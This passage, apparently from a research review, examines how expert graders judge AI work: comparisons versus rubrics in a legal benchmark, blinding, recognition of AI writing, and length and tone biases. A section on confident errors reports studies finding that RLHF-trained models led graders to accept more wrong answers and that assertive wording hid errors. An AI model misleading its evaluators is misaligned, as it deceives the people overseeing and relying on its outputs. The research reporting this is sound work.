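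Two lawyers picked at random favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. If they had chosen independently, with the same lean towards the higher level, they would have agreed 55.7% of the time, so their choices show no sign of a shared standard beyond that lean. But a shared standard would have been hard to detect, because the lawyers were usually looking at different versions of the documents. Only three comparisons involved exactly the same pair, while the rubric scores had 206 overlaps, with an agreement coefficient of 0.442. The study therefore can't show which method makes lawyers agree more about the same document.

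Comparisons save time, but probably less than the difference between the medians. Each document appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, so by the last one the lawyer had already read both documents. Comparing two unfamiliar memos would take longer. Graders also need to make many comparisons. At the lawyers' pace, comparing each document ten times would take 10 to 19 minutes for each one, depending on whether a comparison counts towards both documents. In that time, a lawyer could give two to four rubric scores.

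### Why the rubrics separated the levels so poorly

Total rubric scores varied widely, so the lawyers were not giving every document full marks. But scores on individual criteria did little to distinguish documents of different quality levels. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The excellent document earned more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

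The content of the criteria may explain this. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six dimensions that the prompts had varied, and most of those matched completeness. Under a criterion for mentioning an exception to the statute, a memo that names the exception in passing earns the same point as one that works out what it means for the client. Penalties explain less. Without them, the pooled rubric scores put the excellent response above the intermediate one on 63% of tasks instead of 57%, and the results for the other pairs changed by three percentage points or less.

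Yang and colleagues took their rubrics from BigLaw Bench, a collection of tasks by the legal AI company Harvey. Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics to judge work on those tasks, not to detect the six dimensions in the prompts. The result therefore counts against these rubrics more than against rubrics in general, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a different set might do better.

The quality levels also have limits. All six dimensions rose and fell together, while a real memo may be thorough but vague. The prompts may also have left traces in the style that lawyers could notice without weighing the law. The higher-level documents were almost always longer, which accounts for part of the advantage of comparisons. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic. But the levels describe the instructions given to the model, and the "good" version of a memo may sometimes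 have been better than the "excellent" one. In those cases, the study would have counted a lawyer's correct preference as an error.

Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice favoured the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with seven years or fewer did so about 74% of the time. If comparisons work by drawing on expertise that lawyers can't put into words, the most experienced lawyers should have favoured the higher level most often. Only seven lawyers had that much experience, so the difference may be partly luck. They may also have cared about something that the prompts did not vary, or preferred a shorter memo.

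### Narrow criteria and broad scales

The word "rubric" covers very different ways of grading. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric has graders give one overall judgment, an analytic rubric has them score several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric has them check whether the answer meets each of a list of small conditions. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies for *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* and found that five-point scales and rubrics that researchers devised for their own study were common. Studies often defined the same label differently. For example, "accuracy" might include agreement with clinical guidelines in one study but not in another.

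The same graders can agree poorly on a broad scale and almost perfectly on a narrow question. In *Evaluating the Competence of AI Chatbots in Answering Patient-Oriented Frequently Asked Questions*, Yüceer-Çetiner, Kazan and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 20 questions in Turkish about corrective jaw surgery. Three surgeons, all co-authors, graded the 60 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Their ICC was 0.338 for overall quality and 0.641 for empathy, both on five-point scales. For "clinical appropriateness", a yes-or-no judgment, Fleiss' kappa was 0.931, which implies they disagreed on only three of the 60 answers.

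But the appropriateness question covered only whether the chatbot appropriately recommended seeing a qualified professional, which graders can usually settle by looking for a referral. The word "appropriately" calls for a judgment of quality, but the surgeons seem to have had little trouble agreeing on what it required. An answer about how long the operation takes could pass or fail because of its referral, whether or not the answer was correct. This difference seems to have mattered, since the surgeons found at most 20% of GPT-4's answers appropriate even though its median score for quality was 4 out of 5. Reading the kappa of 0.931 as agreement that an answer was clinically sound would therefore mean trusting it far too much.

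The answers themselves also contribute to the gap between the coefficients. About 60% passed on appropriateness, while quality scores clustered near the top of the scale, which lowers an ICC. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* reports the opposite pattern for 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions, mainly about vascular care. Graders agreed closely on a five-point quality score similar to the surgeons', with a weighted kappa of 0.829. On two rubrics written for the study, they matched on 98.2% of answers, but kappa was only 0.491 because nearly all the answers had received the same score. Broad scales can therefore be reliable, and a low kappa on a narrow criterion may come from disagreement over just two answers.

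A yes-or-no format does not guarantee close agreement either. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, pairs of experts marked whether answers to 101 tasks met each criterion in detailed rubrics. Their kappa was 0.589, higher than the roughly 0.37 for HealthBench's physicians but far below the surgeons' figure. To mark a criterion such as "explains convincingly why the client's programme is lawful" yes or no, a grader still has to make the whole legal judgment.

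Sample answers can help clarify what a score means. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave AI graders rubrics with extra context and three sample essays. The human graders' scores came from the original rubrics. On one set of essays, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores for ideas and the human scores rose from 0.474 to 0.552. The same changes slightly reduced Llama 3.1's agreement with the human graders on several criteria. Examples might help experts more consistently, but the experiment didn't test this.

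### Gates, penalties and weights

Whoever writes a rubric that adds up points must decide how many good features make up for a serious fault. Suppose a legal memo earns one point for each of 18 elements and loses two for citing an invented case. A complete memo with an invented case scores 16, and a sound memo that omits three elements scores 15. Few lawyers would choose the first memo. A four-point penalty would reverse the order, so the ranking depends on a penalty that the rubric's writer chose before seeing either memo.

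One solution is to avoid weights, as Huynh and colleagues did by ranking one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule avoids arbitrary trade-offs, but it can't rank two essays if each is better on a different criterion. They also found that such cautious ways of combining scores tended to lower agreement between human and AI graders.

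*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) handles the worst faults separately. Its 25 tasks ask for complete financial models, such as a spreadsheet that values a company for a buyout. Graders first check whether a model is unusable, for example because it takes data from the wrong fiscal period or contains fixed numbers with no formulas. They then score between five and eleven categories using written descriptions of each level. The penalties reflect the work needed to repair a mistake, which gives graders a practical basis for discussing the weights. A fault that runs through the whole spreadsheet carries a larger penalty than one an analyst could fix in a minute.

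The graders' scores reportedly correlated at 0.986. The detailed rubrics, which contain up to 140 criteria, probably helped, and so did the material, since a grader can check whether a figure matches a company's filing or a formula links to the right cell. Scores also ranged from about 35% to 89%, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. A correlation does not show whether one grader was consistently harsher than another. Grading in this detail took more than two and a half hours per task, and experts graded only ten of the 25 tasks.

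Even a careful total can hide whether work is worth correcting, which is what a client most needs to know. On those ten tasks, human experts averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. Graders also judged whether it would be quicker to repair each submitted model or start again. They would have started again on one human expert's model, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's ten, even though an average of 61.8% suggests work that needs some correction.

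### What a consistency filter removes

Researchers could delete criteria that produce disagreement, as Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did in *FinResearchBench II*. They collected reports from ten AI research products on 104 questions that users had asked a financial service, such as whether a company's shares were a good long-term investment. AI models then read the reports and wrote 14,450 yes-or-no criteria for judging them.

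Three AI graders applied every criterion to all ten reports on its question. Luan and colleagues kept the 3,687 criteria on which the three agreed for every report, then dropped those that didn't distinguish between the products, leaving 2,600. Nearly all of the criteria dropped at this second step were met by every report, and only 31 were failed by every report. We would expect this because the criteria were written from the reports, so they describe what the products did well and are likely to miss anything that all ten left out.

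To check the AI graders, Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts judge a sample of 4,052 pairings of a criterion with a report. When the analysts and the AI graders were each unanimous, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.67% of the time. So the filter finds criteria that people can apply consistently. But the AI graders disagreed among themselves on 245 pairings where the analysts were unanimous, and one such disagreement is enough to remove a criterion.

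Requiring the AI graders to be unanimous on all ten reports is a strict test, and it magnifies small differences in consistency between criteria. The graders were unanimous on 84.8% of the sampled pairings. If every criterion had that chance of unanimity on each report, independently of the other reports, only 19% of criteria (0.848¹⁰) would pass. With a 95% chance on each report, 60% would pass.

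Those differences may be more common for some kinds of quality than for others. When Luan and colleagues had one AI model repeat its grading three times, its verdicts changed on 10.0% of judgments about insight and 6.9% of those about following instructions. If the same rates applied to the filter, 35% of the criteria about insight would remain after ten reports, compared with 49% of the criteria about following instructions. Luan and colleagues don't report how many criteria of each kind remained, so the actual loss is unknown. The product rankings hardly changed when they required only two of the three AI graders to agree, but they didn't compare these rankings with one based on the unfiltered criteria.

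An invented example shows how reliability can rise while validity falls. Suppose a report's quality depends equally on coverage and insight, which are unrelated. Graders score coverage with a reliability of 0.9 and insight with a reliability of 0.4. The sum of the two standardised scores has a reliability of 0.65 and a correlation of 0.79 with true quality. Dropping insight raises the reliability to 0.9 but lowers the correlation with true quality to 0.67.

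The filter does no harm if the qualities are strongly correlated. If true coverage and true insight correlate at 0.8, coverage scores alone correlate with overall quality at 0.90, slightly better than the 0.87 for coverage and insight scores added together, because the noisy insight scores add little new information. Researchers therefore need to check whether anything else in the rubric captures the same quality before they delete a criterion. For the emotional-support replies in *What Users Cannot See*, experts agreed well about how much a reply soothed the user but poorly about how much it endorsed the user's view. A strict filter could therefore leave a rubric that rewards comfort without measuring whether the chatbot was just agreeing.

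Rewriting an unreliable criterion is usually better than deleting it. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compared human and AI answers to each item of a checklist for appraising studies of post-traumatic stress disorder. It then revised the checklist and tested the new version on studies from other fields as well. Testing on other fields matters because a rubric revised to fit one set of answers may work well only on that set.

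### Using both methods

A panel can use a short rubric to reject answers with disqualifying faults and then compare the answers that pass. For a chatbot's replies to patients, the rubric might fail any reply that recommends a drug that interacts with one the patient takes, however kind and clear the reply is. Physicians then compare the remaining replies, judging each as a whole, so they can consider qualities the rubric doesn't list. Including a fixed reference reply, known to be barely acceptable, would help set a minimum standard, since a reply that usually loses to it is probably not good enough.

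*ResearchQA* (2025), a test of AI answers to scholarly questions, asked experts to rate how fully each answer covered every rubric item, from 0 to 4. The experts also chose between pairs of answers, with the option of calling both bad. With both sets of judgments, researchers can check whether rubric scores predict experts' choices. In this study, rubrics brought AI graders' choices closer to the experts'.

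Yang and colleagues suggest two other combinations. Graders could read a rubric before comparing answers, so that they consider the same points without having to score them. Alternatively, researchers could derive the criteria from comparisons experts have already made. The experts would need to say why they preferred each answer, and the researchers would turn the recurring reasons into criteria and test them on new tasks.

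When the new criteria fail to predict the experts' choices, the rubric may be missing an important quality, or the experts may be rewarding something that shouldn't count. The reasons experts give may help show which, though people don't always know why they preferred an answer. JudgmentBench's documents and both sets of judgments are public, so other researchers can write new rubrics for the same 30 tasks and test whether they predict the lawyers' choices better than the originals did.

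## What hiding the author does and does not achieve

Lawyers' opinions of a memo's author can affect the result, whether they score memos or compare them. Researchers guard against this by blinding, which usually means hiding whether a person or an AI model wrote each answer. Without blinding, a physician who distrusts chatbots may search an AI answer for mistakes and read a colleague's more generously, while an enthusiast may do the reverse.

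Researchers who compare several AI models can also hide which model wrote each answer, so that a product's reputation doesn't influence its grade. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a 2026 study in which twelve US clinicians graded answers without knowing whether they came from a general model such as GPT-5.2 or a medical product such as OpenEvidence. A clinician who used OpenEvidence every day might otherwise have favoured it. But every answer in that study came from an AI system, so hiding the model's name did nothing about a grader's attitude to AI in general.

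Hiding each grader's scores from the others keeps their judgments independent. A grader who has seen a colleague give a 2 may hesitate to give a 5, which makes their scores agree more closely without making them more accurate.

Many studies don't report whether they hid the author. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a review of 142 studies in which people graded medical AI, reports that 29% used blinded grading, 14% did not, and 56% gave no information about blinding.

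### Experiments that change the label

Researchers can test how much the author's identity matters by showing graders the same answer under different labels. Professionals sometimes seem not to care who wrote the advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that, in a randomised study, internal medicine faculty physicians rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed they came from.

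Patients cared a little more than the faculty did about who wrote the text. DHInsights' *Patients prefer AI-written messages … until they learn “who” wrote them* (2025) describes a Duke University survey about replies to medical messages. The 1,455 respondents mildly preferred the AI-written replies but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. This is compatible with the faculty result, because a patient's satisfaction can reasonably depend on whether their doctor took the time to write. A physician deciding whether to follow a recommendation about someone else's care has less reason to mind who wrote it.

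In other experiments with physicians, labels did affect ratings, but not always in the same direction. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice* reports an experiment in which 138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine received advice about chest X-rays, labelled as coming from an AI model or a human expert. The radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI, while the less specialised physicians rated both about equally. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a similar experiment in which physicians rated correct advice higher when it was labelled as coming from AI.

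The radiologists rated the AI advice lower but did not ignore it. Accurate advice improved both groups' diagnoses whatever its label, and 27% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis after receiving inaccurate advice. A label can therefore affect how graders rate an answer more than how they use it.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that experts rated AI-written medical answers significantly higher when they did not know the source. The radiologists' reaction fits a wider pattern. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject found a tendency to distrust algorithmic advice, strongest among highly trained experts. But the faculty study shows that researchers can't assume every panel of physicians shares this distrust, or correct for it by a standard amount.

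Author labels usually have modest effects on ratings. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), the same AI advice was rated 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality with an expert label than with no label. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random rating from the labelled group would be higher than one from the unlabelled group about 63% of the time. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment with US adults, the label accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should follow it. Effects of this size could change whether a chatbot or a doctor is rated higher, but only if their ratings would otherwise be close.

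A study that compares blinded with unblinded grading may miss the effect of blinding if it also changes other things. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, had five physicians in an Israeli hospital question three AI tools about 25 difficult cases and rate the answers. The same physicians then submitted 25 new cases and rated answers without knowing which came from AI. The median rating for AI answers was 4 out of 5 both times (p = 0.90).

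In the first stage, however, the physicians asked the questions themselves, with up to ten attempts per case. In the second, researchers questioned the AI tools and gave all the answers a similar layout, length and style. If physicians enjoyed running their own searches but marked AI answers down when they knew the source, the two effects could have cancelled out. The sample was also small enough that, by the researchers' calculation, they could have missed a difference of half a point if ratings had a standard deviation of 1.

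### Whether graders recognise AI writing

Experts can sometimes recognise an author by style even when the name is removed. For GDPval, OpenAI's test on work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but did not alter the work itself. They acknowledge that experts may still have recognised the models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Rewriting everything in a uniform style would have hidden these clues, but it would also have changed the form in which a client receives the work, which is part of what the experts were judging.

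Short answers are easier to disguise. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, the researchers told both AI systems to act like law professors and to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if a question needed nuance. They also standardised all the answers' typography and formatting. They kept words of praise and encouragement, which people associate with chatbots, because the professors often used them too.

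The match was imperfect because the word range came from sample answers that professors had written to their own questions, not from the quick answers later compared with the AI's. The professors could also have learned to recognise the AI systems' style without consciously asking who had written an answer, since each judged 150 to 200 pairs and every pair contained at least one AI answer.

In some studies, blinding fails almost completely. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 drug questions sent to a German hospital's advice service. They deleted phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and put each pair of answers in random order. Two of the three graders still identified all 70 of ChatGPT's answers, and the third identified 69. Length may have helped them tell the answers apart, since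 ChatGPT's had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77.

All three graders preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, and their agreement on these preferences, measured by alpha, was 0.943. But they would have agreed just as closely if they had recognised the chatbot's answers and voted against them every time.

Experts are often much less reliable at recognizing AI writing. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (Doru, 2025) reports that physicians and humanities scholars picked out the AI essay from a pair in 70% of 69 attempts. In a study of recommendation letters for academic promotion, 32 reviewers, most of them full professors of medicine, each read eight letters and identified the author correctly 59.4% of the time. *ChatGPT-created letters of recommendation are nearly indistinguishable from human-authored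 letters, study finds* (Dolan, 2023) reports that reviewers gave higher scores to letters they believed a person had written, although scores did not differ between AI-written and human-written letters.

### Measuring how well blinding worked

Researchers test blinding by asking graders to guess who wrote each answer. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated and ranked all the answers before they were asked which ones they thought an AI had written. Asking earlier might have encouraged them to look for signs of AI while scoring.

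Drug trials have a simple way to summarise such guesses, which works equally well here. The blinding index is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. If a share $p$ of the guesses is correct and nobody abstains, the index is

$$B = 2p - 1$$

The index is 0 if graders did no better than chance, 1 if they were always right, and negative if they were wrong more often than right. Two more studies in the table have a negative index. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists rated replies to a newspaper's advice column, some by the column's experts and some by GPT-4. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read discussions of difficult cases, some by a medical journal's experts and some by an AI system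 called CaBot.

| Texts | Correct guesses | Blinding index |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about drugs | 98.6–100% | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Medical student essays | 70% | 0.39 |
| Recommendation letters | 59.4% | 0.19 |
| Psychological advice | 45% | −0.10 |
| Diagnostic discussions | 26% | −0.48 |

Chance can move the index away from 0. The letter reviewers made 256 guesses and got about 152 right. Random guessing would have produced about 128 correct answers, give or take 8, so they probably had a slight ability to tell the letters apart. The Swedish clinicians' 45% is compatible with random guessing. The physicians' 26% is too low for that, even though it counts one "unsure" as an error. They could evidently tell the two kinds of text apart, but tended to mistake CaBot's for the human expert's.

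The index also shows how far prejudice could tilt a comparison. Suppose graders add a bonus of $b$ points to any answer they believe a person wrote, and the study has equal numbers of human and AI answers. The human answers' average lead over the AI's then changes by

$$b \times B$$

If reviewers identify the author correctly for 59.4% of each kind of letter, they credit a person with 59.4% of the human letters and 40.6% of the AI letters. The difference, 0.19, is the index. A half-point bonus for text credited to a person would therefore give the human letters an undeserved lead of only 0.09 points. In the study of drug advice, the same bonus would have given the physicians' answers nearly the full half point. That is still small beside the reported gap in quality of information, where the graders gave the physicians' answers a median of 5 and ChatGPT's a median of 2. For CaBot, the bonus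 would have favoured the AI by 0.24 points, because the physicians so often took its text for a person's.

When the index is near 0, graders' guesses about authorship don't bias the comparison between human and AI answers. They can still bias individual grades, because a grader who guesses at random may mark down any answer they take for AI.

### Why guesses and scores go together

The Swedish clinicians' scores followed their guesses much more closely than they followed the true author:

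| | Written by AI | Written by expert | Believed AI | Believed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |

Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret the right-hand columns as a bias towards experts. If the whole 1.70-point gap in empathy were bias, the clinicians' beliefs would account for nearly half of the variation in those scores. But with an index of −0.10, the bias would still have added only about 0.17 points to the AI's lead of 0.40.

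But the gap may not reflect any bias. The clinicians guessed the author in the same questionnaire in which they scored the text, and a warm, perceptive reply may have led them to think that an expert wrote it. Suppose half the AI replies and half the expert replies deserve a 4, and the rest deserve a 2. If the clinicians score every reply correctly, then attribute the 4s to experts and the 2s to AI, they guess right half the time, so the index is 0. The replies they attribute to experts still score two points higher than the others, even though the guesses did not affect the scores. The higher scores for recommendation letters that reviewers thought were written by humans could have arisen in the same way.

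There is some direct evidence that graders reason like this. One physician thought a human expert had written CaBot's text, partly because it was "well reasoned". CaBot also outscored the journal's experts on all four measures of quality, which may be why the physicians so often guessed the author wrong.

Graders can also guess correctly that a chatbot wrote an answer because the answer is bad. One of ChatGPT's worst errors in the study of drug advice was to describe Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A pharmacologist who reads that will think the answer is bad, and may also conclude that no physician wrote it. Krichevsky and colleagues warn that recognising the chatbot may have led the graders, who were also co-authors of the study, to confirm what they already believed. But the guesses alone can't show whether graders gave lower scores because they recognised the chatbot or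 recognised it because of its errors.

Graders' reasons for guessing that AI wrote a text help a little in judging whether their scores reflect prejudice. The experts who read the student essays based their guesses mainly on repetition, redundancy and problems with coherence. Errors of content had little bearing on whether they guessed correctly, so they could recognise AI writing without checking whether it was right. But a lower score for a repetitive essay would not prove prejudice, because repetition makes an essay worse.

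Comparing graders who read the same answer but guessed differently about its author isn't enough either. This removes differences between answers, but a grader who disliked the answer may have guessed AI for that reason. Assigning author labels at random solves the problem, because the label then can't depend on the answer's quality or the grader's reaction to it. A study that relies on blinding could add a small experiment of this kind, using answers left out of the main comparison, to estimate the bonus $b$ for its own panel. Multiplying $b$ by the blinding index would give a rough estimate of how much recognition had biased the main result.

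### When every answer comes from an AI

Many panels grade only AI answers, so there is no human author to hide. Jafari's psychiatrists did not know which of four models had written each reply, but one psychiatrist still marked down nearly every reply for failing to remind the user that it came from an AI. That criticism could not apply to a human therapist's reply. The low scores reflected the psychiatrist's view of how chatbots should behave, and hiding the model's name could not remove that view.

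Holding a chatbot to a different standard from a person is not necessarily prejudice. A chatbot can't examine a patient or phone the next day to see how they are, so a physician may reasonably want it to send someone with chest pain to hospital sooner than a colleague would. Other graders may think a chatbot should never recommend a dose, even an accurate one. Their low grades would be a poor measure of medical accuracy, but might help a company decide what its product should be allowed to do.

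A general dislike of AI that lowers every score equally is a form of severity and doesn't change how models rank, but graders' views about particular behaviour can. For example, if one model states doses and another refers users to a pharmacist, which one ranks higher may depend on how many graders think chatbots should leave doses to pharmacists.

Researchers can ask about these opinions before grading starts. Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave their physicians a questionnaire on resistance to change and found no association between their responses and how they rated the answers. But with only five physicians, a correlation had to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. General resistance to change is also an indirect measure of what someone thinks a chatbot should do. Researchers could test this more directly by asking graders whether a chatbot should ever recommend a dose, then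 checking whether their responses predict how they score replies that recommend one.

Researchers could also randomise the labels, giving the same AI replies to two groups of clinicians and telling one group that a chatbot wrote them and the other that a physician did. If the first group scored nearly every reply lower, that would suggest a general distrust of AI. If the groups differed only on replies that recommend a dose, the clinicians would be applying a rule to chatbots that they don't apply to colleagues. The researchers could then write that rule into the rubric or ask graders to score it separately.

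## Length, polish and confident tone

Graders who don't know who wrote an answer can still see how long and neatly laid out it is and how confident it sounds. If physicians all tend to prefer longer replies, their grades will often agree, and readers can easily mistake that agreement for a shared professional standard.

Length can also be a sign of quality. A memo that deals with an exception to the Anti-Kickback Statute needs more words than one that overlooks it. Experts who prefer longer memos may therefore have read them carefully or may have relied on length instead, and researchers can rarely tell which from the grades alone.

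### Making the weaker document longer

The original comparisons in JudgmentBench can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of pairs, and excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers chose the higher-level document only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't simply picking the longer one, but length could still have influenced them.

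To find out, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge new versions of pairs they had already compared. The excellent document in each pair was unchanged, but the same AI model wrote the lower-level one again, with the same quality instructions and a word target that reversed the difference in length. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the intermediate one had 900, the new intermediate one would have about 2,100.

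| Excellent document compared with | Judgments | Preferred at original lengths | Preferred after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues then split the excellent documents' original advantage into a part that goes with length, $L$, and a part that doesn't, $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

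Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance was associated with length. The model implies that lawyers would have preferred the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents had been equally long.

This calculation assumes that being longer helped the excellent document as much as being shorter later hurt it. It also assumes that the rewriting changed nothing else the lawyers cared about, which is harder to accept. A 2,100-word memo may give better advice because it covers points that the 900-word version left out. If such improvements took 10 percentage points from the excellent documents, the share attributed to length falls to 41%. If the extra words were mostly padding that made the rewritten documents worse, and the excellent ones gained 10 points as a result, the share rises to 90%.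 Even if the assumptions hold, the confidence interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%, because only 12 lawyers took part.

Yang and colleagues don't call the whole effect bias, for much the same reason: good legal work often means handling unusual cases and drawing fine distinctions, which takes space.

Another of their results looks more like the lawyers taking a shortcut. In the original comparisons, lawyers favoured the higher-level document 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of the time when it was largest (over 960 words). If they had been rewarding the amount of extra analysis, they should have favoured it more often as the difference grew, unless they also lost patience with the longest documents. Yang and colleagues think the lawyers may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was. They add that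 such shortcuts may partly explain why comparisons were so quick.

### Measuring style in the contracts answers

The answers in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* were much shorter. To see whether style could explain the AI's success, the researchers measured seven features of each answer's wording and sentence structure, ignoring its meaning. They then used the differences in these features between two answers to predict which one a professor would choose.

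Only length was clearly associated with winning more often. The model's estimates imply that an answer one standard deviation longer than another, but otherwise alike on these measures, would win about 65% of the time. Confident tone made no detectable difference, and the confidence interval rules out a win rate above about 54% for an answer one standard deviation more confident. Legal references, nuance and organisation had no clear effect either.

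Two features that should help students, "pedagogical support" and "clarity", were associated with losing. The researchers measured pedagogical support partly by counting question marks, and clarity with the Flesch reading-ease score, which rewards short words and short sentences. An answer that uses "consideration" and "promissory estoppel" correctly gets a poor Flesch score but may be clear to a law student, so the professors probably weren't rejecting clear explanations.

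The AI answers won more often than these features predicted, especially in the tenth of comparisons where their predicted chance of winning was lowest. The researchers take this as a sign that content accounted for some of the AI's advantage. It probably did, but unmeasured aspects of style would leave the same gap. For example, an answer can sound authoritative without words like "clearly", and it can seem thorough because it names three considerations, even if it doesn't weigh them.

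The estimate for length may be too high, because the statistical model had no separate term for whether an AI wrote the answer. If the AI answers were both longer and better reasoned, the estimate would include some of the effect of their better reasoning.

### Confident errors

Earlier experiments gave more reason to worry about tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed AI models to write more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The workers noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training a model on human ratings makes it more assertive.

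In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested how graders are affected by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Graders had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer to a reading question or programming problem was correct. After the training, they accepted the models' answers more often, but the answers were not correct more often. Graders' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

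Later work with professional graders is more reassuring but not conclusive. The contracts professors didn't noticeably favour confident wording. In King and Worthington's 2026 study of peer reviews, the AI reviews that judges preferred also made fewer incorrect claims than the human ones. So by 2026, persuasive AI advice could also be more accurate than human advice.

Hosking and colleagues tested whether people notice errors, while the contracts study measured which answers win. A confident tone could make people miss an occasional serious mistake without making confident answers win more often overall. If both answers in a pair sound equally confident, tone can't affect which one wins, but the professor may still miss an error in either.

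### Formatting and accuracy in office work

Presentation is part of the job when the product is a slide deck or a spreadsheet. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially strong on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, including following instructions and getting calculations right. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that GPT-5 did better on plain text and Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, though different formats tended to come from different occupations.

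A single win rate combines these strengths according to how much weight the graders happened to give each one. A company that needs tax calculations rather than sales presentations might reasonably choose GPT-5 despite Claude's better overall result.

GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Black squares appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting faults. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted the model to check its work and look at its pages as images before submitting them. The squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. Better formatting may not account for all of that rise, because the prompt also asked the model to check for correctness and be less verbose.

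The experts' stated reasons may also exaggerate the role of formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues assigned each written explanation to only one category, so a complaint about both black squares and a doubtful formula would count as one or the other. A black square is also much easier to notice than a formula that leaves out a month of sales.

### Charging for length in HealthBench

Rubrics may protect against these effects because graders check for specific content. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared two AI graders with physicians on 50 medical cases. Scores from the grader that used a rubric had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for the grader that gave an overall score. They attribute the second grader's generous scores partly to length bias. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, and it favours the rubric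 grader because the physicians used the same rubric.

Rubrics can also reward length themselves. A reply that mentions ten possible causes of a headache has more chances to meet a criterion than one that mentions the two likely ones. OpenAI therefore began to adjust its scores for length in April 2026, both on HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional, a version for questions from clinicians. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the relationship between length and score. For HealthBench Professional, the result is

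$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - 1.47 \times \frac{\text{characters} - 2000}{500}$$

Replies longer than 2,000 characters lose points, and shorter ones gain them. On the main HealthBench test, the penalty is about twice as large, at 2.99 points per 500 characters.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
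| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |

On HealthBench Professional, adjusting for length lowers scores by 3.8 to 8.4 points and leaves the order of the models unchanged. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last after the adjustment, because its replies averaged 4,222 characters and most of the other models' replies averaged under 3,000.

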